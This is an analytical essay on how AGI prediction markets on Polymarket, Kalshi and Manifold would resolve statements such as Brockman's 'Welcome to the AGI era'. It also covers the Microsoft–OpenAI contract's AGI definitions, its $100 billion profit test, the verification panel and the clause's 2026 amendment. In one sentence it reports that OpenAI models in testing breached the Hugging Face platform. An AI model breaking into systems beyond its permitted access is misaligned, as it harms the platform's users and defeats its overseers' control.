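The main real-money markets are on Polymarket and Kalshi. Polymarket's rules appear in ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026). Kalshi's appear in *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* and *When will any company achieve AGI?*, two pages from Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet that lists the contracts.

| | Polymarket: OpenAI | Kalshi: OpenAI | Kalshi: any company |
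|---|---|---|---|
| Who must speak | OpenAI or "an official representative" | OpenAI | Any publicly traded company, or a private one that at least two of the listed news sources cover |
| What they must announce | That OpenAI has created AGI | That OpenAI has attained AGI | Explicitly, that the company has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI |
| Latest deadline | 31 December 2026 | 31 December 2029 | 31 December 2030 |
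| Evidence | Official information from OpenAI, and also "a consensus of credible reporting" | OpenAI | The company, US securities filings and 19 news organisations |

None of the three defines AGI. The company that makes the announcement can use any definition it likes, or none.

The any-company market accepts announcements from the most speakers but has the strictest wording. It rejects statements about "AGI-like", "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" systems unless the company also says outright that it has achieved AGI. The market would therefore pay out if a firm announced "AGI" but not if it announced "an AGI-level assistant", even if it meant the same thing by both. The strict wording makes the market easier to resolve, because a resolver can search a press release for the required words without asking what the firm meant.

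The same market's news-coverage requirement excludes start-ups founded just to make the announcement, but on the natural reading it applies only to private companies. A tiny listed software firm with a falling share price could therefore settle the market with one press release, even if nobody believed it.

### Who decides

Kalshi resolves its own contracts, and its OpenAI contract names OpenAI as the only source. Kalshi therefore shouldn't settle the contract on a newspaper's report that OpenAI has declared AGI unless it can trace the declaration to the company.

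Polymarket uses UMA's "optimistic oracle", which accepts a proposed outcome unless someone challenges it during a waiting period. The proposer must be on an approved list and put up a bond. Anyone can challenge the outcome by putting up a bond as well. The first challenge normally cancels the proposal and starts a new round, and a second challenge sends the question to a vote of UMA token holders. The losing side forfeits its bond.

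Token holders earn rewards for voting with the eventual majority and lose some tokens for voting against it. Voters therefore have a reason to consider how others will read the rules, which may differ from their own reading. Voters can also be anonymous, so some may have money on the result.

Reviewers disagreed about how risky Polymarket's wording was. ClearMarket gave it a C for clarity, partly because it names more than one source without a rule for resolving conflicts between them. Orrery, another site that tracks prediction markets, rated the resolution risk as low and found no obvious warning signs. ClearMarket's assessment looks better after September, when headlines about OpenAI's president didn't quite match what he said.

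### What the price measures

All of these prices predate the launch of GPT-6 Astra, the model that prompted the September statements.

| Market | When | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi and Polymarket: OpenAI, during 2026 | Around December 2025 | 11% to 15% |
| Kalshi: OpenAI | April 2026 or earlier | 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028, 44% before 2030 |
| Polymarket: OpenAI, before 2027 | Mid-May 2026 | 14% |
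| Polymarket: OpenAI, before 2027 | 3 June 2026 | 12% |
| Kalshi: any company | June 2026 or earlier | 64% before 2029, 71% before 2030, 73% before 2031 |

The prices in the first row come from The Information, a technology news site. Such a price reflects the chance that a company will make a particular statement, not the chance of AGI, so traders with very different estimates of the chance of AGI can value a contract equally. Suppose one trader thinks OpenAI has a 60% chance of building AGI by the deadline, but only a 20% chance of announcing it if it does. She also thinks it would never make a false claim. For her the contract is worth 12 cents (0.6 × 0.2). A second trader puts the chance of AGI at only 10%. He thinks OpenAI would announce real AGI 30% of the time, and would announce it 10% of the time even without having it. He also values the contract at 12 cents (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.1),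 but three-quarters of that comes from cases in which the announcement would be false.

The any-company prices imply a 19% chance that a company will announce AGI during 2029 if none has done so before then (7 points out of the remaining 36), but only a 7% chance for 2030 if none has by the start of that year (2 out of 29). This drop makes more sense for announcements than for technology. AI systems will presumably be better in 2030 than in 2029, but companies that have said nothing for several years have probably shown that they don't want to make the claim. The drop could also occur because traders dislike tying up money for years and may not bother to correct a long-dated price.

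Kalshi's two markets also differ on the chance of an announcement before 2030, at 71% for any company and 44% for OpenAI. If the prices came from the same day, the 27-point gap would suggest a sizeable chance that another company makes the announcement and OpenAI doesn't. This is plausible because The Information reports that two markets on Manifold had Google DeepMind as the favourite to develop AGI first. If DeepMind did, a Kalshi contract on OpenAI's announcement could expire worthless even though AGI had arrived.

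Traders have bet very little money in some of these markets. By 3 June 2026, total trading in the Polymarket AGI contract had reached only about $78,000, and on one day in mid-May it was $10. The Information reported that bets on OpenAI's latest model, by contrast, had reached nearly $10 million in a single week. One person with a few thousand dollars could probably have moved the AGI price substantially.

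### What Brockman and Huang said

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In a closed briefing for reporters, the company's president and co-founder, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes these remarks from a report by The New Stack. Brockman expected people to look back in a couple of years and date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and added, "I think it might be about this model."

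A reporter then asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era."

Brockman's most direct statement exists in two versions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, relays the Washington Post's account, in which Brockman left it "up to the reader" to decide whether Astra qualified and said, "I think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." The word "personally" bears on whether OpenAI made the announcement, since it presents the view as Brockman's own. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, also describes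 it as his personal belief.

Brockman had been more tentative in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (Thompson, 2026), which appeared the next day but was recorded before the launch. According to Bu Shuqing's Chinese summary for the news site Wallstreetcn, he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI, and that in a sense the AGI era had already begun.

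OpenAI as a company may have gone slightly further. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it described Astra as likely marking the onset of AGI. Brockman specified neither of OpenAI's two definitions of AGI. Franzen explains the term with the one in OpenAI's Charter, while Constantin uses the other, which is about being generally smarter than humans.

A few days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived and congratulated the OpenAI team, as Times of Oman's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* (2026) reported on 7 September. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reported that this was his second such declaration of the year. In the first, he pointed to the popularity of AI agents.

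### The rules applied to the words

| Statement | Polymarket: OpenAI | Kalshi: OpenAI | Kalshi: any company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman: "Welcome to the AGI era" | No, because it describes a period and not something OpenAI has made | No, for the same reason | No |
| Brockman: "it might be about this model" | No, because of "might" | No | No |
| Brockman: "For me personally, I do think we're there" | Arguable | Doubtful | No, because it isn't an explicit statement that the company has achieved AGI |
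| OpenAI: Astra likely marks the onset of AGI | Arguable, but "likely" counts against it | Doubtful | No |
| Huang: "AGI has arrived" | No, because he doesn't represent OpenAI | No | No, because he doesn't say that Nvidia has achieved it |

The case for a Yes on Polymarket is better than it first appears. The rule requires an announcement by an official representative, not a formal declaration or a statement of company policy, and a company's president speaking at its own product launch surely meets it. Brockman was talking about AGI when he said "we're there", and he was presenting an OpenAI model. A listener could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI had just claimed to have achieved AGI.

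Still, No seems the better reading. Someone announcing that his company has created AGI doesn't normally leave the audience to decide whether it has. When a reporter offered Brockman the chance to make a formal declaration, he instead talked about what kind of concept AGI was. Kalshi's OpenAI contract is even harder to satisfy, because it doesn't mention representatives and a personal opinion is weak evidence of what the company has announced.

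Press coverage isn't enough for a Yes resolution, because only an announcement counts and the reports don't agree on whether OpenAI made one. They broadly agree about Brockman's opinion. In Constantin's headline, he says that AGI has arrived, and Fried reports that he believes it has. But an AI-assisted news item, KPRC AM 950's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived* (2026), states that OpenAI "has not confirmed AGI status".

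Huang's statement is the clearest of the five, but it doesn't meet the criteria for Yes in any of the three markets. The any-company contract pays when a company announces its own achievement, so a chief executive can't trigger it by praising another company's model. If Brockman had said "OpenAI has achieved AGI", all three markets would have had a strong case for Yes without any change to Astra.

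### Reasons to speak and reasons to stay silent

A company controls whether these markets pay out, and many of its reasons to speak or keep quiet have little to do with what its models can do. By September, OpenAI had one less reason for caution, because the term "AGI" no longer had any effect under its agreement with Microsoft. Other legal reasons probably remained. A flat statement that OpenAI has created AGI is a claim about a product, and an unhappy customer or investor could later quote it in court. An executive's statement of personal belief is much harder to prove false.

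Companies have a commercial reason to announce AGI, because the claim attracts attention. Siegler thinks AGI has become a marketing term and that OpenAI used it as one. But he also expects such claims to feed the public backlash against AI, because people will hear that AGI is here and notice that, for example, their computers still can't automatically get their mothers home from the airport. OpenAI had a particular reason to be careful that week, because declaring AGI would invite people to ask whether it could control what it had built. Fried notes that Astra was the first model to reach the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity risk, and that worries about the pace of AI had grown since July, when OpenAI models in testing breached the AI platform Hugging Face.

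The phrase "Welcome to the AGI era" gave OpenAI most of the publicity of claiming to have built AGI, with little of the risk. Siegler predicted that every headline would use the phrase, and both Fried's and Franzen's did. If a vague phrase works this well, a company may never need to make the plain statement that would resolve these markets, even if its researchers all believe they have built AGI.

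Huang had less to lose if his claim proved wrong, because it was about another company's product. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with 400,000 more on the way. Customers who believe that this many chips produced AGI have a reason to buy more of them.

### Trading by insiders

Some people know what a company will announce before it does. An employee who had seen the script for the Astra launch could have bought or sold contracts with very little risk. At 12 cents per contract, $1,000 would buy about 8,300 contracts on Polymarket, which would pay about $8,300 if the script contained the required sentence. But a purchase that size would have driven up the price, since the market had only about $9,100 in liquidity in May. Low trading volume limits what an insider can earn and makes a sudden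 large bet easy to notice.

People who don't work for a company can also have inside information about its announcements. OpenAI sent launch materials to Franzen's publication in advance, reporters attended the briefing before their articles appeared, and Thompson had already recorded Brockman's views on AGI. Kalshi's any-company contract bars anyone who holds important non-public information from trading, which would cover all of them. It also bars employees of the organisations it names as sources. That list includes "Company", so a literal reading would exclude the staff of any company that might make the announcement. The Information reports that companies have been rushing to stop employees from betting on confidential information.

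Insider trading would make prices in these markets more accurate in a narrow sense, as its defenders argue, because an insider's bet moves the price towards what the company is about to say. But the information is a publicity plan that the public would learn within days anyway, and the insider's profit comes from traders who had no way of knowing it.

An insider may also be able to change the outcome. Someone who drafts a company president's remarks could add or remove "we have achieved AGI", and a speaker answering questions can choose the words on the spot. Editing a speech would not affect a question that requires a model to learn Montezuma's Revenge. The sums in the Polymarket contract were far too small to tempt a company president, but they might tempt someone more junior, and the temptation would grow with the size of the market.

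### When the market's creator decides

Some of Manifold's play-money markets resolve on somebody's judgement rather than a test or an announcement. One, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, linked to Metaculus' weak AGI question but wasn't bound by its conditions. It was to resolve Yes if weak AGI had been achieved "in retrospect" and industry experts agreed. The creator explained that both he and a majority of experts would have to agree it had been achieved. An undated copy of the market shows a 29% chance.

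Manifold traders objected to almost every part of these criteria. One called them very vague. Another thought industry experts would exaggerate what their own products could do, and compared asking them to asking a car salesman how good the car is. He wanted a scientific test, such as a Turing test. A third trader pointed out that "Turing test" is poorly defined and that ChatGPT had already beaten some versions. Others asked what would happen if nobody ran the required tests, or if the experts declared weak AGI even though no system had mastered Montezuma's Revenge.

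The creator admitted that "a majority of industry experts" was a vague measure and said he would use common sense. He was also betting No in his own market. He expected AI to reach weak AGI by the deadline but doubted that the experts would recognise it, so his bet was about expert opinion, much as a bet on Polymarket is about OpenAI's choice of words. The bet also gave him a stake in his own ruling, since he could block a Yes by not being convinced. He was open about the bet, which helped, but a trader on the other side had to trust him to rule against his own interest.

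The September statements show why the car-salesman objection matters. Brockman, whose company sells the model, and Huang, whose company sells the chips, both said that AGI had arrived, and both are industry experts on any ordinary definition. The AGI Society, a research association, answered on 10 September that neither man had named a definition or a test, and that researchers have no generally accepted one. If a market's creator had to count experts that week, the result would have depended largely on whether people with something to sell were included.

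The main argument for relying on judgement is that a person can follow the spirit of a question rather than its fixed wording. A sensible market creator would ignore a failing software firm's press release claiming to have achieved AGI, though Kalshi's any-company rules would apparently require a payout. She could also find that AGI had arrived even if every company's lawyers stopped it from saying so. She wouldn't need to decide whether the word "personally" turns an announcement into an opinion, because she could look at what the model does.

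Resolution by personal judgement works best when the creator explains beforehand how she would treat the likely hard cases, and doesn't bet. Traders can then predict her decision even if they disagree with her idea of AGI. The creator of the 2025 market answered some questions about such cases but mostly appealed to common sense, which gives traders little help when they are betting because they disagree about what AGI is.

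## The $100 billion profit threshold in the Microsoft–OpenAI agreement

In 2023, Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly agreed that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profit. The companies had far more at stake than the traders on Manifold, and they chose a financial threshold instead of relying on anyone's common sense. The threshold is a poor measure of intelligence, but it makes more sense as a way to protect Microsoft as an investor.

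### Why the licence needed a boundary

When Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in 2019, OpenAI explained that its research needed a lot of capital. It chose to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" because building a product, the obvious way to raise the money, would have meant changing its focus. Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that licensing was meant to fund the work on AGI, and that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any particular technology.

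OpenAI kept AGI out of the licence because unrestricted access to it might concentrate too much power in one very large company, according to *Leaked Documents Show OpenAI Has a Very Clear Definition of 'AGI'*. Because the licence covers only pre-AGI technology, it works only if both sides can tell when AGI has arrived. Suppose OpenAI finishes a model that does most office jobs well and a few badly. Microsoft, which helped pay for the model, can sell it to every company that uses its software, but only if the model isn't AGI.

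Accounts differ on how much Microsoft would have lost. According to Willison, its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have become void. *Leaked Documents* limits the loss to technology that OpenAI develops after achieving AGI. This narrower version fits the phrase "pre-AGI technologies" better, since a model built before AGI is still a pre-AGI technology afterwards. It would have let Microsoft keep its existing products, though they would have become outdated, whereas the broader version would have required Microsoft to withdraw them.

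The 2019 contract became public in 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the 36-page contract defines AGI almost exactly as OpenAI's Charter does. However, the Charter refers to "systems", while the contract refers to "a highly autonomous system". On a strict reading, a collection of specialised products would therefore not count, however much work they did together. The contract kept the Charter's other ambiguities.

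### What the 2023 agreement reportedly required

The Information reported the profit test in December 2024, based on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. The companies had not disclosed the agreement itself. As Willison quotes the report, AGI would be achieved "only when" OpenAI had developed systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. That total was about $100 billion, according to the documents. The agreement's term for this standard was reportedly "sufficient AGI".

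This account doesn't specify that the profits must come in a single year, and it requires the ability to earn them, not profits already earned. Other outlets tended to omit these details. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* assumed that the figure meant annual profits, though its author admitted being unable to read the original article. According to heise online's *General artificial intelligence*, a model would count as AGI "as soon as it generates" at least $100 billion. Windows Central wrote "up to $100 billion", which, read literally, sets a maximum instead of a minimum.

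Whether the threshold applies to total or annual profit matters, because a company that makes $20 billion in profit a year reaches a total of $100 billion in five years without making $100 billion in any one year.

Replacing "only when" with "as soon as" also turns a necessary condition into a sufficient one. Under "only when", a system must have the ability to generate the profits to count as AGI, but it might have to meet other conditions too. Under "as soon as", OpenAI achieves AGI once it makes the money, even if its systems meet no other condition.

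### Where the number came from

The figure came from OpenAI's corporate structure. In 2019 its nonprofit set up a "capped-profit" company to raise money from investors. Investors received a share of future profits, up to a limit, but no vote on how management ran the company (Fortune, 2025). After all the investors had received their maximum, the remaining profit was to go to the nonprofit.

Evidence from the Musk trial shows how high these limits were. Ground News' *Michigan's $20 Million OpenAI Bet Becomes A $2 Billion Jackpot* gives the University of Michigan's limit. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) gives the limits for Microsoft and the nonprofit, which contributed intellectual property instead of cash.

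| Investor | Contribution | Maximum return | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | $20 million | $2 billion | 100 |
| OpenAI's nonprofit | $60.8 million | $6.08 billion | 100 |
| Microsoft | About $13 billion | $92 billion | About 7 |

In a July 2019 email that GeekWire found in the court filings, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, wrote that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies" and that she wasn't sure it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic".

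Microsoft's $92 billion would account for most of the $100 billion, so the threshold was probably close to the point at which Microsoft could expect its full return. However, David Schizer, a tax-law expert who testified for Musk, said that OpenAI needed to make $275 billion to pay all its investors in full under the 2023 terms. The Information's $100 billion figure covers only the "earliest" investors. If OpenAI paid all investors in proportion to their limits, the earliest would receive their full $100 billion only when OpenAI had distributed the whole $275 billion. The required profit could therefore have been $275 billion if the test counted only the early investors' share of profits, or $100 billion if it counted all of OpenAI's profits.

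The limits were also due to grow. Luciano-Adams reports that Microsoft's was to rise by 20% a year from 2025, on top of inflation, until OpenAI had paid it. Four increases of 20% would take $92 billion to about $191 billion. The Information defines the threshold by what investors were entitled to before giving the total, which suggests that the threshold would have grown too. In that case, the profit required to meet the agreement's definition of AGI would have risen every year, even if AI itself had not changed.

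### What the threshold lets in and keeps out

Suppose a firm sells an email assistant for $20 a month and keeps $4 as profit. With 260 million subscribers, it makes about $12.5 billion a year, and its total profit reaches $100 billion after about eight years. The assistant doesn't have to improve or do anything except draft emails. But if the threshold rises by 20% a year, the firm never reaches it, because the target goes up by $20 billion in the first year alone.

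Now suppose another firm builds a system that costs $20 billion a year to run and does work that employers used to pay $1 trillion a year for. Three rivals have equally good systems, so the firm can charge only 5% more than its costs. At $1 billion in profit a year, it would take a century to reach $100 billion. Its customers would save about $979 billion a year, none of which counts toward the threshold.

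If the firm gives the same system away, it makes no profit. This is more plausible for OpenAI than for most companies, since its stated mission is to benefit all of humanity.

OpenAI projected revenue of $4 billion for 2024, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft-OpenAI Deal Defines AGI as $100 Billion Profit Milestone*. At that level, the $100 billion threshold equalled 25 years of revenue, before any costs. Windows Central reported that OpenAI might lose $44 billion before making its first profit in 2029. If those losses counted against the total, OpenAI would then have had to earn $144 billion in profit to reach the threshold.

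The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* adds that, according to a source of The Information, Microsoft would get access to any technology OpenAI developed by 2030. If the test had required OpenAI to have already earned the profit, the company would have had only a year or two of profits to count toward it before 2030. The test could have affected Microsoft's access before then only if the ability to earn the profit was enough.

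### What "ability to generate" adds

A test of ability treats some of these cases differently.

| Case | $100 billion already earned | Ability to generate $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Email assistant making $12.5 billion a year | Passes after eight years | Arguably passes much earlier, once its sales are predictable |
| System doing $1 trillion of work, with equal rivals | Passes after a century | Depends on whether the resolver assumes today's prices or those of a monopolist |
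| The same system without rivals, given away | Never passes | Probably passes, because its owner could have charged for it |

The second column handles the free system better but the email assistant worse. Without a time limit, almost any profitable product could eventually generate $100 billion. A product that makes $1 billion a year in profit would qualify if it were expected to sell for a century. A resolver could reasonably limit the period to the system's commercial life, which is short for an AI model. A model that its developer replaces after two years would have to make $50 billion a year to qualify.

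OpenAI could have offered several kinds of evidence that a system was able to generate $100 billion in profits, such as signed contracts, a serious offer to buy the system, or profits from a trial in a few industries, scaled up to the rest of the economy. Each relies on a forecast. If a product earns $5 billion in profit in its first year, its total profits reach $100 billion in the twentieth year if annual profits stay level, the ninth if they grow by 20% a year, and the sixth if they grow by 50%. Two accountants who agreed on the company's books could therefore disagree about whether it had achieved AGI because they expected different growth.

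By May 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, which makes little sense unless they expected it to make much more than $100 billion over the years. That valuation doesn't settle whether OpenAI has met the threshold, because investors were also paying for models it hadn't built yet, and the test covers only systems it has already developed.

Measuring how much of a company's profit comes from its AI is also hard. Some of a chatbot's profit comes from a familiar brand, a good sales team or cheap electricity. In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, and Michael Bhaskar proposed a money-based test that largely avoids this problem. As Directions on Microsoft (2025) describes it, someone gives an AI $100,000 to invest and sees whether it can turn that into $1 million. The result depends much more directly on the AI's decisions, but one success could be luck, since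 an AI that staked everything on fair bets would have a one-in-ten chance of reaching $1 million.

### Is it a reasonable definition?

The best argument for the threshold is that it protected Microsoft. Under the Charter definition alone, Microsoft might have spent $13 billion and then lost the licence just as the technology became valuable. A test based on investors' maximum returns would prevent this, because the licence couldn't end until OpenAI had systems capable of paying what it owed. On this view, "AGI" in the agreement was the name for that point. Creative Collaboration's *What is AGI?* (2025) objects that the threshold "conflates commercial success with cognitive capability", which is true but matters little to two companies that only need to know when a licence ends.

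A defender can also point out that the Charter refers to "economically valuable work". A system that outperforms people at most paid work should be able to make $100 billion if its owner has no close rivals. This is a reasonable argument for treating the ability to make that much as a requirement for AGI. It doesn't show that any system with that ability is AGI, since the email assistant could have it too.

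The third argument is that accountants can audit profit but not "outperform". However, a company has considerable control over how much profit it reports. OpenAI's 2018 terms for investors, which TechYes' *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) quotes, left it free to put all its cash flow back into research. Microsoft could also affect the figure. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) reports that Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026. Such payments are mostly costs for OpenAI, so they reduce its profit. Under a test of earned profit, Microsoft would have been collecting payments that delayed the loss of its own licence.

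The word "ability" in the reported wording makes the threshold hard to manipulate through spending, because a resolver can ask what OpenAI would have earned if it had spent less. But the answer would be an estimate, so the parties lose most of the advantage of a profit figure that auditors can check.

A more serious objection is that a profit threshold works against the AGI exclusion if OpenAI excluded AGI from the licence to keep one company from controlling it. Microsoft could have kept its access to a system that outperformed people at most work until someone could show that the system would make $100 billion. That delay would probably have been short if the system had no close competitors, because it would obviously have been able to make that much. But if several companies had similar systems, competition could have held profits down for years, during which the technology could have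 changed a great deal.

A dollar threshold also depends on money keeping roughly its present role. OpenAI warned investors in its 2018 terms that this role might be uncertain once AGI existed. If AGI did disrupt the economy that much, a fixed sum of money would be a poor way to recognise it.

### Two definitions in one agreement

The profit test supplemented the Charter wording rather than simply replacing it. Slashdot's summary of The Information's report includes both, and The Decoder describes the profit requirement as "one key addition" to a definition based on outperforming humans at most commercially valuable work. If a system had to meet both conditions, the email assistant would fail because it doesn't outperform people at most work. The system with strong rivals would meet the Charter's condition but might still fail on profit. This reading also fits the words "only when", which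 leave room for a second condition.

The two definitions may instead have served different purposes. Steven Molo, a lawyer for Musk, said in court that the 2023 agreement had expanded Microsoft's access to include AGI itself. If so, Microsoft's access would have continued after OpenAI built AGI in the Charter's sense, until OpenAI reached the higher standard. The term "sufficient AGI" fits this reading, since it implies that some AGI would not be sufficient.

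## Who could declare AGI under the agreement, and how the clause ended

Until October 2025, it was up to OpenAI to decide when its own systems had met whichever definition of AGI applied, and the company stood to gain from the decision.

### The board's power to declare

Wired reported in June 2025 that the agreement had a separate procedure for each of its two definitions of AGI. OpenAI's board could declare on its own that the company had reached AGI in the Charter's sense, which would cut Microsoft off from the new technology. Microsoft had to approve any claim that OpenAI had reached "sufficient AGI", the profit standard. The separate procedures make it more likely that the definitions served different purposes, since a single combined test would hardly need two.

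The agreement also reportedly barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI by itself, and under the Charter definition Microsoft couldn't stop OpenAI from announcing that it had built AGI.

OpenAI had kept AGI out of the licence to limit Microsoft's power, but by October 2024 its executives reportedly saw the exclusion as a way to get a better contract. They needed one because OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a company that could issue ordinary shares. *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (Nolan, 2025) reports that money promised by SoftBank and other investors depended on the change. The main obstacle was the talks with Microsoft, which took nearly a year.

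A possible declaration of AGI could help OpenAI in these talks even if the board never made one. If Microsoft saw a 10% chance of a declaration that would cost it $50 billion, removing the board's power would be worth about $5 billion to Microsoft, however far OpenAI was from AGI. Public remarks could raise that probability without any change in the technology. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was "now confident we know how to build AGI", as *OpenAI has an AGI problem* reports.

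Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely, based on one high-performing model. The Charter's wording made this possible, because the board could choose whichever reading of "most" or "outperform" best suited that model.

A more precise definition of AGI would have given the board less discretion. Wired also described an unpublished OpenAI paper, "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities", which sorted AI systems into stages. Its sources thought the paper's specific claims about capabilities could have made it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI later. If OpenAI had published such a scale and placed its own models near the bottom, Microsoft's lawyers could have quoted it against a declaration a year later. OpenAI described the paper as an early attempt at terminology, not scientific research. Whatever OpenAI's reason for not publishing it, a vague definition gave the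 company more bargaining power.

The threat was limited, though, because Microsoft supplied much of OpenAI's computing power and would probably have sued. A lawsuit over the licence could have deterred the investors OpenAI was trying to raise money from.

### The agreement of October 2025

In September 2025 the companies signed a non-binding memorandum, which Microsoft (2025) announced without giving any terms. The full agreement followed on 28 October. Microsoft supported the restructuring and afterwards held about 27% of the new company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion. Several of the terms in the summary published by OpenAI (2025) depended on AGI.

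If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would now have to verify the declaration, which dealt with Microsoft's main worry. The summary includes no way for Microsoft to start the process, so the panel could apparently block a premature declaration but not force an overdue one. That matched the companies' incentives fairly well, because verification would end OpenAI's payments to Microsoft and so gave OpenAI more reason to declare too early than too late.

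Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any models that came after AGI. This was the biggest change because it reversed the original exclusion, so a declaration of AGI could no longer deprive Microsoft of OpenAI's best products. The extension came "with appropriate safety guardrails", a phrase whose meaning the companies could have disputed.

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research, meaning its confidential methods for developing models, would however last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Research also covered models that OpenAI intended only for internal use. It didn't cover a model's architecture or its weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and Microsoft kept its rights to those.

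Suppose the panel had verified AGI in 2028. If OpenAI had released the qualifying model as a product, Microsoft could have kept selling it for four more years but would have lost its rights to the methods used to build it. If OpenAI had kept its strongest model for its own researchers, Microsoft would have lost its rights to that model too. That loss could have been serious if the researchers were also using the model to help design the next one.

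OpenAI would owe Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI, although it could spread the payments over a longer period. Microsoft's licence would stay exclusive "until" AGI, and until then its cloud service, Azure, would be the only cloud offering OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the models.

Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI, alone or with other companies. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* points out that these companies could include OpenAI's competitors, and that Microsoft had begun buying AI from one of them, Anthropic, a month earlier. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI before anyone had declared it, limits on computing power would apply. OpenAI gave no figure for the limits, saying only that they were much larger than the systems then used to train leading models. A limit that looked generous in 2025 might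 have become restrictive within a few years, since developers keep building larger systems.

These terms depended on AGI in different ways. The revenue share and the research licence would end when the panel *verified* AGI, and the computing limits when someone *declared* it. The exclusive rights would last until "AGI", with no mention of declaration or verification. Suppose OpenAI had declared AGI in March and the panel had agreed in September. Microsoft could have exceeded the computing limits from March, but OpenAI would have owed its share of revenue until September. It isn't clear when the exclusive rights would have ended. If the panel had instead rejected the claim in September, Microsoft might already have spent six months training a model above the limit. The full contract may have dealt with these cases, but the companies didn't publish it.

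### A panel with no announced members or standard

The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* points out that the companies never disclosed who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or what they meant by AGI. They also didn't explain how they would choose the members, how long a decision could take or whether OpenAI could try again after a refusal. Metaculus, by contrast, specifies who settles disputes over its weak AGI question.

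The choice of members could easily have decided the result. For example, three experts might apply the Charter's definition to a model that does nearly all office work but can't control a robot. An economist votes yes because the model does more than half of all paid work, measured by wages. A computer scientist votes yes after watching it work for a month without help. A roboticist votes no because most occupations involve some physical work. The model qualifies by two votes to one, but it would fail by the same margin if a second roboticist replaced the economist.

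In commercial arbitration, each side often names one member of a three-person panel, and those two choose the third. If Microsoft and OpenAI had done this, the third member's idea of AGI might have settled a dispute worth billions of dollars.

Neither company's chief executive seemed to find the term very useful. The Decoder reports that Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, two months before signing an agreement that depended on it. In a joint podcast, he and Microsoft's Satya Nadella offered no common definition or timeline. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also said they wanted a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and would "define what that means" when the time came. A panel that has to verify a claim needs the definition before it starts, even if a research team does not.

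### How the clause ended

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced a large funding round that included Amazon, Microsoft's biggest rival in cloud computing. In a joint statement that day, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said that nothing about their relationship had changed since October 2025, including the contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it. The statement confirmed that the contract defined AGI but didn't quote the definition, so it doesn't establish whether the contract still used the Charter wording from 2019, the reported profit test from 2023 or some combination.

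The companies amended the agreement exactly two months later. According to the summary OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April, its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. The table compares the terms that depended on AGI, including those that had already stopped doing so, before and after the amendment.

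| Term | What would end it under the October 2025 summary | April 2026 summary |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | The end of 2032, with or without AGI | Unchanged |
| Exclusivity of that licence | AGI | Already over |
| Azure as the only cloud for OpenAI's API | AGI | Already over |
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Verification by the panel | The end of 2030, subject to the cap |
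| Microsoft's licence to research methods | Verification or the end of 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| Computing limits if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI | A declaration of AGI | Not mentioned |

Commentators quickly concluded that the AGI clause was gone. In *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, Foley (2026) reads the phrase about technology progress as removing the "until AGI" condition. Field reaches the same conclusion in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*, as does Willison, though he adds "as far as I can tell".

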